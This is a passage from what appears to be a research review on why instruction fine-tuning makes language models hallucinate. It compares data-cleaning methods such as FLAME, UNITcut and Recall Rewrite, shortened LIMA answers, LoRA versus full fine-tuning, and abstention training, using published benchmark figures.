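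Two details in Wu and colleagues' own numbers count against unfamiliar claims as the main reason. By their measure, LIMA's claims were the more familiar ones. The published scores appear to be the uncertainty minus 1, and read that way, the median claim had an uncertainty of 0.78 in LIMA's information-seeking answers and 0.95 in LFRQA's. (LIMA's long answers give the model more context for each claim, which may make them look more familiar than they are.)

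Adding LIMA lowered truthfulness by an average of 4.8 points with its original answers and 4.6 points after UNITcut removed unfamiliar claims. The edited version lowered truthfulness in 14 of 16 comparisons. If unfamiliar claims caused most of the damage, removing them should have reduced it more. However, UNITcut could edit only LIMA's information-seeking answers, so unfamiliar claims may have remained in the other five sixths of the dataset. Imitation beyond knowledge and style imitation therefore both remain possible explanations for LIMA's effect.

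### Training a model on its own answers

Another way to keep unfamiliar claims out of training answers is to have the base model write them. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao et al., 2024) first tested this with biographies. Llama-2 7B wrote two sets of training biographies of the same 500 people, one from its own knowledge and one with passages from a search tool. On a separate test of 183 people, search raised the base model's FActScore, a measure of factual accuracy, from 39.1 to 55.4. But without search, the model fine-tuned on the search-assisted biographies scored 35.7, lower than the 37.9 scored by the model fine-tuned on the unassisted ones.

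The difference is small, but it was far larger in preference training, where a model learns to favour one of two answers. A model trained to prefer search-assisted biographies to its own scored 23.5 and made 34.9 errors per biography, while one trained to prefer the more accurate of its own biographies scored 41.6 and made 20.7 errors. This suggests that accurate training answers can make a model less accurate if it couldn't have written them unaided. However, the search-assisted text may also have differed from the model's own in style, so the preference results don't isolate the effect of unfamiliar facts.

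For general instruction data, FLAME separates prompts that need facts from those that don't. Prompts such as "Tell me a story about a pig who goes to the moon" keep their human answers. For each prompt that needs facts, the base model generates ten answers to train on, using five similar prompts and their human answers as examples. Lin and colleagues applied this to Llama-2 70B and 3,200 examples from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers.

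| Llama-2 70B | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with five example biographies | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1 |
| Fine-tuned on human answers | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7 |
| Fine-tuned with FLAME | 19.9 | 19.5 | 49.5 |

FLAME removed about a quarter of the false claims and only 6% of the correct ones, and an automatic judge rated the resulting model just as helpful on general requests. On FAVA, another collection of factual requests, the scores were almost the same (54.4 with human answers and 54.2 with FLAME).

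In the first row, the base model already made many false claims. Fine-tuning on human answers doubled their number, while the number of correct claims rose by about 40%. Inheritance from pretraining can't by itself explain the increase in false claims. Longer answers account for some of it, but the share of claims that were false also rose.

### Evidence Rewrite and Recall Rewrite

FLAME treats everything a model generates as part of its knowledge, but base models also generate falsehoods. Becker and colleagues proposed two methods that check the claims and compared them with FLAME and UNITcut. All four methods started from the same 3,468 opening question-and-answer pairs from Open Assistant's English conversations. The researchers trained every version from Qwen 3 4B for five epochs with the same settings.

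Like FLAME, Evidence Rewrite starts from the base model's own answer. The base model expands it into a longer draft, GPT-4o-mini splits the draft into claims and checks them against Wikipedia, and the supported claims go into a new answer. The prompt for extracting claims contains the instruction that "listed references should be ignored", so the method does not check reference lists for invented citations.

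Recall Rewrite starts from the human answer and quizzes the base model about each factual claim in it. GPT-5-mini writes five questions per claim, and the base model answers each one twice. A claim counts as known if

$$\#\{\text{questions with an answer that entails it}\}\ge 2 \quad\text{and}\quad \#\{\text{questions with an answer that contradicts it}\}\le 2$$

GPT-5-mini then removes the unknown claims from the answer, or replaces the whole answer with an abstention if too little is left. About 79% of the factual claims passed, and 302 answers became abstentions. The procedure cost about $44.

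Recall Rewrite deleted from one answer the true claim that dark matter makes up roughly 85% of the matter in the universe, because the base model gave 27%, dark matter's share of mass and energy combined, in all ten replies. The test also makes mistakes. It removed the claim that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596, even though nine of the ten replies had the right year, because three questions led the model to name the wrong city. About 5% of the deleted claims had support from at least six of the ten replies. Some abstentions also make no sense, including one in reply to a simple logic question from which no claim had been removed.

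The table shows the results for 500 biographies. The numbers of false claims follow from the published counts and percentages.

| Training answers | Abstentions | Supported claims | False claims (approx.) | Share supported | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| UNITcut | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
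| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

FLAME did not help here, perhaps because a model with 4 billion weights writes less accurate training answers than one with 70 billion. The methods ranked in much the same order on WildHalu, where the share of supported claims was 76.6% with the original answers, 73.0% with FLAME, 80.1% with Evidence Rewrite, 81.2% with UNITcut and 84.2% with Recall Rewrite.

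Recall Rewrite's FActScore of 76.4 greatly overstates its accuracy because Becker and colleagues count each abstention as a fully supported answer, whereas Min and colleagues left abstentions out of the average. The 252 abstentions contribute 50.4 points, and the 248 biographies the model wrote average about 52. Those 248 people are also better known than the ones it abstained on. When the model trained on the original answers wrote about the same 248 people, 49% of its claims were true, compared with 56% for Recall Rewrite. Accuracy on these people therefore rose by about 7 or 8 points, while the headline score rose by 42. Becker and colleagues warn that the higher score reflects a more conservative model.

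The abstentions were mostly appropriate. In 224 of the 252 cases, fewer than 40% of the claims in the other model's biography were true. For example, the other model described the Danish archer Maja Jager as a Swedish singer who had won a television contest. The Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva was the only person for whom Recall Rewrite abstained and the other model was mostly right. Recall Rewrite's abstentions were less appropriate on WildHalu, where 8 of the 55 concerned subjects that the other model described well. For one of these, the blood thinner Lovenox, all 21 of the other model's claims were correct.

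The best method depends on how much a user minds errors. UNITcut removed about a third of the false claims and kept practically all the supported ones, while Recall Rewrite removed more than three quarters of the false claims but also half the supported ones. This trade-off between truthfulness and informativeness may partly reflect the limits of a small dataset. Alibaba's assistant version of Qwen 3 4B abstained on 243 people but still produced 6,100 supported claims, more than any model in the table, although its training was much more extensive and its data are not public.

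### Varying only the share of known claims

The methods in the table differ in several ways, including who wrote the answers and how many became abstentions. Becker and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment, comparing versions of a dataset in which all, half or none of the factual claims in the answers were familiar. Each version had the same 1,777 answered prompts, the same 302 abstentions and the same training settings. They always kept statements that required no factual knowledge, and when they had a choice of which claims to keep, they chose at random.

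| Known claims in training answers | Claims per training answer | Abstentions, biographies | Supported claims, biographies | Share supported, biographies | FActScore, biographies | Share supported, WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% | 69.9 | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% | 38.7 | 78.7% |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% | 38.4 | 79.0% |

All three models were trained on the same 302 abstentions, but one abstained on 214 people and another on 4, so a lack of abstentions in the training data can't fully explain guessing. The result fits imitation beyond knowledge well. When the training answers contain many facts unfamiliar to the model, its knowledge no longer predicts which prompts call for an abstention, and it learns to answer nearly every prompt.

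On WildHalu the numbers of abstentions were 97, 45 and 22, so the pattern was the same but weaker.

Becker and colleagues could not hold the number of claims per answer constant, because unknown claims were rarer. The model trained on answers with only unknown claims made about 5,700 false claims in its biographies, while the one trained on known claims made about 2,500. Answer length is unlikely to explain this difference, because the answers with only unknown claims were the shortest, and training on shorter answers should have reduced the number of false claims.

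A more serious problem is that known and unknown claims probably differ in ways besides familiarity. The claims a small model doesn't know are likely to include many exact dates, quantities and minor names. Removing the known claims from an answer would then leave obscure details without the basic facts around them, and training on such answers could teach the model to volunteer obscure details. The experiment also used only one base model and one dataset. It is still the best evidence so far that unfamiliar claims in ordinary instruction data make a model guess more.

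Recall Rewrite's advantage over UNITcut on biographies seems to depend largely on how many abstentions it puts into the training data. In another test, Becker and colleagues varied how strictly Recall Rewrite selected claims and used only 100 abstentions each time. With the usual selection rule, the model abstained on 66 people instead of 252, and 43.9% of the claims in its biographies were supported, slightly below UNITcut's 45.1%.

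### Results for OLMo 3

Becker and colleagues repeated the main comparison on OLMo 3 7B, whose developers publish versions saved after each stage of training. They could therefore compare cleaned SFT data with the later stages that commercial assistants also go through.

| OLMo 3 7B | Abstentions, biographies | Supported claims, biographies | Share supported, biographies | FActScore, biographies | Share supported, WildHalu |
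|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official version after SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7% | 34.7 | 77.9% |
| Official version after preference training | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7% | 66.3 | 76.6% |
| Official version after reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% | 72.4 | 78.5% |
| Original Open Assistant answers | 3 | 5,347 | 37.3% | 35.2 | 77.9% |
| Recall Rewrite | 120 | 3,730 | 47.3% | 56.6 | 82.7% |

Recall Rewrite improved on the original answers here as well, though the model abstained on fewer than half as many biographies as Qwen had. It did better than all three official versions on WildHalu, but on biographies the final official version made more supported claims, both in total and as a share of all its claims. The official model still answered almost every question after SFT and learned to abstain mainly in preference training, so later training can evidently correct much of this behaviour. Becker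 and colleagues didn't test whether starting that training from a model fine-tuned with Recall Rewrite would help further.

### Whether the models merely say less

Cleaned data might help only because the models say less. Later claims in a long answer are probably less reliable, so a model that stops sooner could be more accurate even if it is just as prone to guessing. The drop in Llama's informativeness and the halving of supported claims under Recall Rewrite both fit this explanation.

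Several results don't fit it. With UNITcut, Qwen 3 4B made about 2,900 fewer false claims in its biographies and almost exactly as many supported ones as before. On WildHalu it made slightly more supported claims than before. Qwen2.5-14B became both more truthful and more informative in most of Wu and colleagues' comparisons, at least according to a judge instructed not to favour long answers. When Becker and colleagues made Recall Rewrite select claims more strictly, with the number of training abstentions fixed at 100, supported claims in biographies rose from 2,989 to 3,198 and their share rose from 43.9% to 49.8%. The model abstained about as often as before.

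A fairer test of Recall Rewrite compares the two models only on the 248 people both wrote about. Its biographies of these people had 12 fewer claims on average than those of the model trained on the original answers, with 4.4 fewer true claims and 7.6 fewer false ones. Dropping 12 claims at random would have removed about 5.8 true claims and 6.2 false ones. The model was therefore somewhat selective about what it left out, but some of that selectivity could come from ending the biographies earlier.

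Neither Wu and colleagues nor Becker and colleagues report a control for UNITcut that deletes a random quarter of the claims, instead of the most uncertain quarter, and rewrites the answers in the same way. This control would show how much of UNITcut's gain comes from removing unfamiliar claims, because any gain from random deletion would come from shorter or rewritten answers.

Length clearly doesn't explain the difference between some answers. Asked about Monocle3, a software package for analysing gene activity in single cells, the model trained on the original answers described a brain implant for Parkinson's disease, and 18 of its 23 claims were false. The Recall Rewrite model described the software and made no false claims. Both models were trained from the same base model on the same questions, so probably the base model had learned what Monocle3 is and training on the original answers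 left the model unable to use that knowledge. That would be closer to factual forgetting than to guessing. But the Recall Rewrite model also gave wings to Glaceon, a wingless Pokémon, and made 15 false claims about it, compared with the other model's 4.

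## Experiments that change the style and length of training answers

Deleting unfamiliar claims also shortens the training answers, and UNITcut made Llama less informative as well as more truthful. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) shortened LIMA's answers without checking which claims the base model knew. They then compared LLaMA-2 7B trained on the short answers with the same model trained on the originals. They attribute hallucination to style imitation. A model that has learned to write long, detailed answers can run out of facts before it reaches the usual length, and it fills the gap with invented ones.

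### How the team shortened LIMA's answers

Ghosh and colleagues gave GPT-4 each prompt and answer. They asked it to keep only what was helpful and factual and to remove "redundant information that increases the depth of the answer", but to leave an answer unchanged if it was already concise or if the prompt asked for code or a summary. The team named the new dataset LIMA-Simple. They trained every model for three epochs and tested it on 800 prompts from just-eval-instruct, a collection that includes LIMA's test prompts.

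The table shows the average length of the training answers and of the answers that LLaMA-2 7B wrote after training on them.

| Training data | Training answers | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 2,504 | 1,164 |
| LIMA-Simple | 523 | 542 |
| Dolly (15,000 examples by Databricks employees) | 358 | 494 |
| Alpaca | 270 | 417 |

Ghosh and colleagues give these lengths in tokens, but Zhou and colleagues' figures imply an average of about 685 tokens for LIMA. Ghosh and colleagues' counts may be in characters, since an English token is about four characters long. In either unit, GPT-4 cut LIMA's answers to about a fifth of their length, and the model trained on the shortened answers wrote answers a little under half as long as before.

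### Ratings by four experts

Four people with doctorates in science or engineering compared the two models' answers and looked up each factual phrase in several sources. They put each pair of answers into one of five categories:

1. Both answers are accurate, and the LIMA model's is more detailed and better.
2. Both are accurate but contain different information.
3. Both are completely inaccurate.
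4. The LIMA model invented facts to prolong its answer, and the LIMA-Simple model did not.
5. The LIMA model got the core facts wrong, and the LIMA-Simple model did not.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that simplifying the training answers "significantly reduces the chances of hallucination". The fourth category matters most for style imitation, but it applies to whole answers, so it can't show what share of the added details were false. The list also has no category for pairs in which only the LIMA-Simple model made an error. Two of the paper's authors then reviewed every answer "for consistency with expectations", which may have biased the results further.

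One pair of answers in the fourth category responds to a request for help with probability. The LIMA model's answer gives a reasonable definition, then names π as the usual symbol for probability and presents a formula for expected return that adds the "Probability of Ruin" to the rate of return. The LIMA-Simple model's answer defines probability in one sentence and adds a vague remark about considering time and money. This second answer contains no invented mathematics, but a student would learn very little from it.

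In another pair, the models were asked who created the Superman cartoon character. Both named Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster. The LIMA model added that the first animated Superman film came out on 30 August 1941 and that the second adaptation was an animated film in 1996. The raters put this pair in the first category, although both details are wrong. The first cartoon came out in September 1941, and the 1996 production was a television series that followed several earlier ones. If the raters often missed errors like these, the study underestimates how much of the added detail was false.

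Short answers can also contain invented sources. When asked whether Facebook had changed its name, the LIMA-Simple model correctly answered that it became Meta in 2021, but added a three-sentence quotation, attributed to the company's blog, that appears to be made up. The raters counted this answer as accurate too.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

The experts compared models whose weights had all changed in training, which is called full fine-tuning. Ghosh and colleagues also used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and trains two small matrices beside each large one. If *W* is a matrix of original weights, the model uses

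$$W' = W + BA$$

where training changes only *B* and *A*. The team set the rank, which is the number of columns in *B* and of rows in *A*, to 8. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, *B* and *A* together have 65,536 weights, compared with about 16.8 million in *W*. The model can therefore change its behaviour in fewer ways.

To measure how much LoRA and full fine-tuning changed the model, Ghosh and colleagues took the fine-tuned model's answers and checked where the base model ranked each token among the possible next ones. They classified a token as unshifted if the base model ranked it first, marginal if it came second or third, and shifted if it came lower. LoRA changed the predictions little, mostly at the beginnings of sentences, while full fine-tuning changed them more, and throughout each sentence. They infer that LoRA teaches a model how to begin a statement, and that the rest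 of the statement comes from knowledge already stored in the model's parameters.

GPT-4 Turbo then graded the answers from 1 to 5 on five qualities. The table shows two of them for models trained on LIMA.

| Base model | Factuality, LoRA | Factuality, full | Clarity, LoRA | Clarity, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 2.94 | 2.32 | 3.25 | 2.91 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 3.12 | 2.23 | 3.40 | 2.81 |
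| Mistral 7B | 3.30 | 1.58 | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion weights) | 3.93 | 3.18 | 4.46 | 3.49 |

LoRA did better than full fine-tuning in every case, but full fine-tuning reduced clarity as well as factuality, and Mistral's clarity score was close to the minimum. Learning unfamiliar facts should not make a model's writing unclear. A more likely cause is the learning rate, which was 0.00005 for both methods, five times LIMA's initial rate. Full fine-tuning usually needs a lower rate than LoRA. One printed answer to a question about what Kevlar is made of repeats the same list of products (sails, tents, rope, cables, concrete) until it breaks off. The raters put it in the fifth category, but it looks more like the output of a damaged model than an attempt at a thorough answer.

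### Scores for LIMA-Simple

Ghosh and colleagues cite the automatic scores as further support for short answers. When LLaMA-2 7B was fine-tuned with LoRA, replacing LIMA with LIMA-Simple raised factuality from 2.94 to 3.16 and helpfulness from 2.89 to 3.70, while depth fell only from 2.17 to 2.08.

However, the experts judged fully fine-tuned models, and the paper reports LIMA-Simple's scores for those models only as averages over all five qualities. On information-seeking prompts, the average fell from 2.48 to 2.29 for the 7B model and rose from 2.32 to 2.40 for the 13B model. A short answer can lose points for depth and gain them for accuracy, so these averages neither confirm nor contradict the human study.

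The LoRA result may be better evidence for style imitation than Ghosh and colleagues' main experiment. If LoRA teaches a model few new facts, LIMA-Simple more likely helped by teaching the model to stop sooner than by keeping unfamiliar facts out of its weights. But a model could learn the habit of stating things it can't recall even if it memorises no particular fact, so the result doesn't rule out imitation beyond knowledge. The gain in factuality was also small.

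### False details borrowed from training answers

To trace where false details came from, Ghosh and colleagues also had experts mark false or unhelpful phrases in answers from fully fine-tuned models. About 72% of these phrases appeared in the training data, and about 89% of their tokens were shifted or marginal, meaning the base model would not have chosen them first.

The experts then read the training examples that contained the phrases and judged whether the model had borrowed each phrase from an example about a similar concept. They judged that 87% of 1,000 phrases from fully fine-tuned models were borrowed this way, compared with 13.9% of 500 phrases from LoRA models. These figures come from LLaMA-2 7B trained on LIMA and on Dolly, but the detailed examples in the appendix are mainly from Dolly. It is unclear how 87% of randomly chosen phrases could be borrowed from the training data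 if only 72% appear there, unless the experts also accepted paraphrases or sampled only from phrases with a match.

After training on Dolly, the model answered that Jim Henson created Superman. One of Dolly's answers lists Henson as a creator of *Sesame Street*. The LoRA version of the same model correctly named Siegel and Shuster, so the base model had almost certainly learned the answer, and the error is probably factual forgetting. The LIMA model differed only in its training data, but the false details about the cartoons in its answer to the same question look more like guessing.

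Ghosh and colleagues reworded some questions to see whether the model would stop borrowing from its training answers. When they asked who was "credited with the inception" of Superman, it named Chester Gould. They count this as correct, but Gould created Dick Tracy. When they asked about the smallest breed of dog, the model still answered "Cheshire Cat" every time, probably borrowing from a training answer that lists famous cartoon cats.

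Some of these matches are too specific to be accidental, but the experts used a loose standard for similar concepts. They linked the dog question to the list of cats because both "talk about some form of animals". Ghosh and colleagues call this a causal analysis, but they never retrained the model with a suspected source removed. Without the *Sesame Street* answer, the model might have named Siegel and Shuster, or it might have named another famous creator. The much lower rate for LoRA does suggest that chance doesn't explain all the matches.

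Borrowing would attach real citations to claims they don't support, an error that most audits don't look for. A model trained on AliceD's answer might cite "(Klämbt, 2009)" for a claim about the immune system, and an audit that checks only whether the work exists would miss the mistake. A researcher could test for borrowing by searching a LIMA model's answers for the seven sources that AliceD cites. If those names kept turning up, the model would be reusing training references, whether or not it also invented new ones.

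### Long answers and multiple-choice tests

Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, viewed long answers much more favourably. They trained models on the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca, and automatic judges consistently preferred these models to ones trained on LIMA. These models also remained competitive on standard benchmarks of factual knowledge, most of which are multiple-choice. The researchers also made a version of the dataset in which a language model criticised the answers and then refined their style, structure and level of detail.

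Length alone apparently does not explain the judges' preference. LIMA's training answers were more than twice as long as those from Alpaca, but models trained on the two sets wrote answers of similar length. Zhao and colleagues conclude that length was not the main reason for their model's success. The similar lengths also suggest that, beyond some point, longer training answers no longer make a model's answers longer.

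Good benchmark scores don't show that long answers are harmless, because a multiple-choice test asks for much less knowledge than writing does. The usual way to grade such a test is to take the option to which the model gives the highest probability:

$$\hat{o} = \arg\max_{o \in O} \; p_\theta(o \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the question and *O* is the short list of options. Suppose the question is when a village bridge opened, and the correct answer is 1874. The model gives 1874 a probability of 4% and 1880 a probability of 6%, and spreads the remaining 90% over many other years. If the options are 1874, 1902, 1931 and 1956, and the model gives each of the last three less than 4%, it gets the question right. If it has to write the year without seeing any options, it will write 1880 if it always takes the most probable year, and it will be wrong 96% of the time if it samples from its probabilities.

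A test also fixes the subject of each question, so a model could keep its score and still add more false details when it writes freely, as style imitation predicts. The same is true of Gekhman and colleagues' short questions. Zhao and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that training on long answers didn't make the models forget much, but weak evidence about guessing. Measuring guessing would require checking the individual claims in the models' long answers.

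### Judges who reward a confident style

Human preferences are no better as a test of accuracy. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied models trained to imitate ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated these models highly for their fluent, confident and well-structured answers. But models trained on a broad collection of ChatGPT's answers did no better than their base models on Natural Questions, a test of short factual answers, and some did worse. Training on more of ChatGPT's answers brought their style even closer to ChatGPT's.

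Their study led Ghosh and colleagues to recruit experts who would look up the facts. It also makes LIMA's preference study harder to interpret, since Zhou and colleagues asked crowd workers which answer was better without telling them to check the answers.

Model judges have similar weaknesses. After training on LIMA, Jha and colleagues' models did well when GPT-4 judged their answers but worse on conventional benchmarks. Training on a few thousand quiz-like examples had the opposite result. Models trained on a mixture of 1,000 examples of each kind did well on both tests. Adding so few examples is unlikely to have taught the models many facts, so the models trained on only one kind probably lost points on the other test because they hadn't learned its format.

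A judge that grades factuality separately may still be responding to style. In Ghosh and colleagues' results for LoRA, Phi-1.5 scored 3.93 for factuality and LLaMA-2 13B scored 3.12, although Phi-1.5 has a tenth as many weights and almost certainly stores fewer facts. Its developers trained it largely on synthetic textbook-like text, and GPT-4 may have mistaken that style for accuracy. Phi-1.5 may also have made fewer or safer claims. The difference of 0.22 points between LIMA and LIMA-Simple is therefore too small to be convincing without checking the claims themselves.

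### Separating style from unfamiliar content

LIMA-Simple can't separate the effects of style imitation from those of imitation beyond knowledge, because shortening an answer also changes which facts are in it. If GPT-4 cut AliceD's answer to a fifth of its length, it would probably keep the claim that glial cells migrate and drop the seven citations. The new answer would be shorter, plainer and more familiar to the base model. GPT-4 may also have removed errors, since it was instructed to keep only factual information, and its wording may have been easier for the model to learn than forum users' wording.

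Measuring the base model's familiarity with the claims in both LIMA and LIMA-Simple would clear up some of the confusion. Becker and colleagues' method could do this by quizzing the base model about each claim, and it doesn't give long answers the advantage of extra context. If the share of unfamiliar claims were the same in both datasets, the improvement would count in favour of style imitation. If the share were much lower in LIMA-Simple, either explanation could account for the improvement.

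Existing results allow a rough estimate of how much length matters. In Lin and colleagues' experiment with Llama-2 70B, fine-tuning on human answers raised the number of claims per biography from 28.8 to 47.9, and the number of false claims from 13.5 to 26.8. At the base model's error rate, 47.9 claims would have included about 22.5 false ones. Longer biographies therefore explain about two thirds of the increase in false claims (9 of 13.3), and the higher error rate explains the rest. Length may also account for part of the higher error rate.

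This estimate shows that length can greatly increase the number of false claims, but other factors may matter too. The best evidence for another factor is Becker and colleagues' controlled comparison, in which short answers made of unfamiliar claims did more harm than longer ones made of familiar claims. Unfamiliar content therefore seems to do harm that length can't explain. The evidence that style does harm of its own is weaker, because Ghosh and colleagues changed style and length together.

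A better experiment would use four versions of each training answer: short with familiar facts, short with unfamiliar facts, long with familiar facts and long with unfamiliar facts. Comparing the two familiar versions would show the effect of length alone, and comparing the two short ones would show the effect of unfamiliar content. The long unfamiliar version would show whether the two effects add up or make each other worse. All four versions should answer the same prompts. Long answers made of familiar facts are only possible on subjects that the base model knows well, so with different prompts they would mostly be about famous people and large countries, and the comparison would mix up length with fame.

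## Experiments that add abstentions and uncertainty flags

LIMA-Simple's answers are shorter than LIMA's, but almost every question still gets an attempted answer. If models guess because their training data contain no admissions of ignorance, as Schulman suggested, shorter answers won't solve the problem. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation more directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* by replacing some training answers with "I don't know" and examining how the resulting models responded to questions they couldn't answer.

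### Relabelling unfamiliar training questions

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. They put each question to the base model 12 times and called it unfamiliar if more than half of the answers were wrong. They then labelled the training questions in three ways:

1. Every question kept its correct answer.
2. Unfamiliar questions got "I don't know", and familiar ones kept their correct answers.
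3. As many questions got "I don't know" as in the second set, but without regard to familiarity.

The first two models mostly gave correct answers to familiar new questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model made more errors and the second abstained more. The third model's behaviour didn't depend on familiarity, although it was trained on as many abstentions as the second. So a shortage of abstentions can't be the whole explanation. Becker and colleagues' controlled comparison supports this, since models trained on the same abstentions then abstained at very different rates.

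Kang and colleagues explain the result with what they call a blind guess. If a model can't connect a question to its answer, it can still lower its loss by learning what the answers to such questions usually look like. The best guess that ignores the question is

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\in D_{\text{unf}}}\mathcal{L}(P, y_i)$$

where *D*_unf is the set of unfamiliar training examples and *y*ᵢ the training answer. In SFT, this guess simply reproduces how often each answer occurs among them. A multiple-choice experiment shows the effect without any abstentions. The training answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but those to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. On unfamiliar new questions, the model's predictions moved towards half B and half C.

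Unfamiliar questions in LIMA usually come with long, confident answers, so a model fine-tuned on it would by default answer unfamiliar questions the same way. But the experiments may not generalize to this case, because they used short answers and new questions from the same dataset, while many real questions are partly familiar. They also can't separate the effect of missing abstentions from the effect of training on answers the model doesn't know, because relabelling an example adds an abstention and removes such an answer at the same time.

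With reinforcement learning, the score for abstaining determined how the model handled unfamiliar questions. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. The model guessed when abstaining also lost 3 points, but abstained when abstaining scored 0. At a score of 0, abstaining is the better choice unless an answer has more than a 60% chance of being right.

Long answers are harder to relabel, because someone has to remove the unfamiliar parts and keep the rest. Kang and colleagues instead trained a reward model to score claims and used its scores for reinforcement learning. A reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers overrated unfamiliar claims, while one trained on Llama 2 7B's own answers, which are mostly wrong on unfamiliar subjects, did not. The share of true claims in biographies was 47% after plain SFT, 53% with the reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers, and 64% with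 the one trained on Llama 2 7B's.

### R-Tuning and the cost of abstaining

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), an earlier method, has the base model answer each training question once and labels the question certain if the answer is correct and uncertain if not. In the main version, each training example keeps its correct answer and ends with "I am sure" or "I am unsure" to match the label. In a variant, an expression such as "It is not known" replaces the answer to each uncertain question.

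The main version usually made confidence a better guide to accuracy. Average precision is high when a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. On new subject areas in ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, it rose from 64.1 to 77.3 for LLaMA 13B but fell from 78.1 to 74.6 for LLaMA 7B.

Zhang and colleagues also tested questions with no answer, such as one about the lifespan of an invented animal called Leogoteo. On three sets of such questions, the 13B model declined 96% to 98%, compared with 2% to 12% after ordinary fine-tuning. These results don't measure *over-abstention*, which means declining questions that the model could have answered, because a model that declined every question would score 100%.

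The results for the variant show the drawback. The table converts the published answer rates and accuracies for LLaMA 13B into shares of all questions.

| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning: correct | Ordinary fine-tuning: wrong | Variant: correct | Variant: wrong | Variant: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, subjects in training | 66.5% | 33.5% | 38.3% | 5.7% | 56.0% |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 41.8% | 58.2% | 23.0% | 7.2% | 69.8% |
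| MMLU, subjects in training | 43.0% | 57.0% | 24.4% | 18.1% | 57.5% |
| MMLU, new subjects | 51.2% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 15.8% | 51.7% |

On ParaRel's familiar subjects, the variant removed more than four fifths of the errors but also over two fifths of the correct answers. The sorting step probably caused much of this loss. The base model got only 41.5% of these test questions right, while ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 66.5%, so the model could probably have learned to answer many of the training questions that counted as uncertain. The variant answered 44% of the test questions, close to the base model's accuracy.

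The model may also have learned to recognise questions that are hard in general, rather than gaps in its own knowledge. GPT-3.5's answers varied more on the uncertain questions than on the certain ones, so many of the same questions were difficult for both models. This may not matter much to users, but it would limit the method on facts that are generally obscure but that a particular model has learned.

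### Measuring both kinds of mistake

In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) measure over-abstention directly. Their prudence score is roughly how often a model declines questions it can't answer correctly. Their over-conservativeness score is how often the trained model declines questions it answered correctly before training.

One set of experiments started from LLaMA-2-Chat 13B, which was already trained as an assistant, and sampled ten answers to each of 8,000 TriviaQA questions. The first method trained the model to abstain on questions where none of the ten answers was correct. The second also added a statement of confidence to the answers for the remaining questions. The third trained on all ten answers but replaced each wrong one with an abstention, so a question the model got right seven times out of ten gave seven training examples with correct answers and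 three with abstentions.

| Training | Prudence, TriviaQA | Over-conservativeness, TriviaQA | Prudence, papers from 2023 | Accuracy, familiar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| SFT with correct answers to unknown questions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 87.7 |
| None, but the prompt invites abstention | 33.8 | 12.5 | 28.9 | 96.8 |
| Abstention if all ten answers are wrong | 47.7 | 9.9 | 34.2 | 95.9 |
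| The same, with confidence in words | 58.9 | 10.7 | 79.9 | 96.8 |
| Ten answers, each wrong one replaced | 67.7 | 15.9 | 86.2 | 96.2 |

The third method declined more unknown questions than the others, but its over-conservativeness rose to 24.4 on questions from another dataset. Helpfulness on general requests hardly changed.

The test on papers from 2023 comes closest to the problem of invented citations. It asks 1,000 questions about scientific papers published too late for the model to know them. The model attempted every question when it had an ordinary prompt and no abstention training. Two of the methods made it decline most of the questions, even though the training covered only trivia. However, a question about a particular paper gives the model a clearer cue to abstain than writing a sentence about brain cells that happens to end in a citation.

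In the last column, SFT with correct answers lowered accuracy by 12.3 points and SFT with abstentions by 4.1, although the second and fourth rows differ only in how the training data treat unknown questions. Yang and colleagues cite Schulman's argument to explain the larger loss. But this column covers questions that the model had answered correctly before training, so the loss is factual forgetting and fits Gekhman and colleagues' results better.

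### Newer methods and the problem of transfer

*GRAIT* (2025) tries to choose better abstention examples. Training on one "I don't know" answer makes the model more likely to abstain on other questions, including some it can answer. *GRAIT* uses each example's gradient, the change to the weights that training on it would produce, to estimate how much it increases abstention on unknown and known questions. Examples that increase abstention on unknown questions barely more than on known ones tend to make over-abstention worse.

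Abstention may generalise less well than Zhang and colleagues suggested when they called it a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" if a question had no answer. When the test prompts left this instruction out, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. It had apparently learned to follow the instruction rather than to recognise unanswerable questions. Users rarely add such an instruction, so this would be a serious weakness in practice. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier work in which abstention transferred poorly to new subjects and models.

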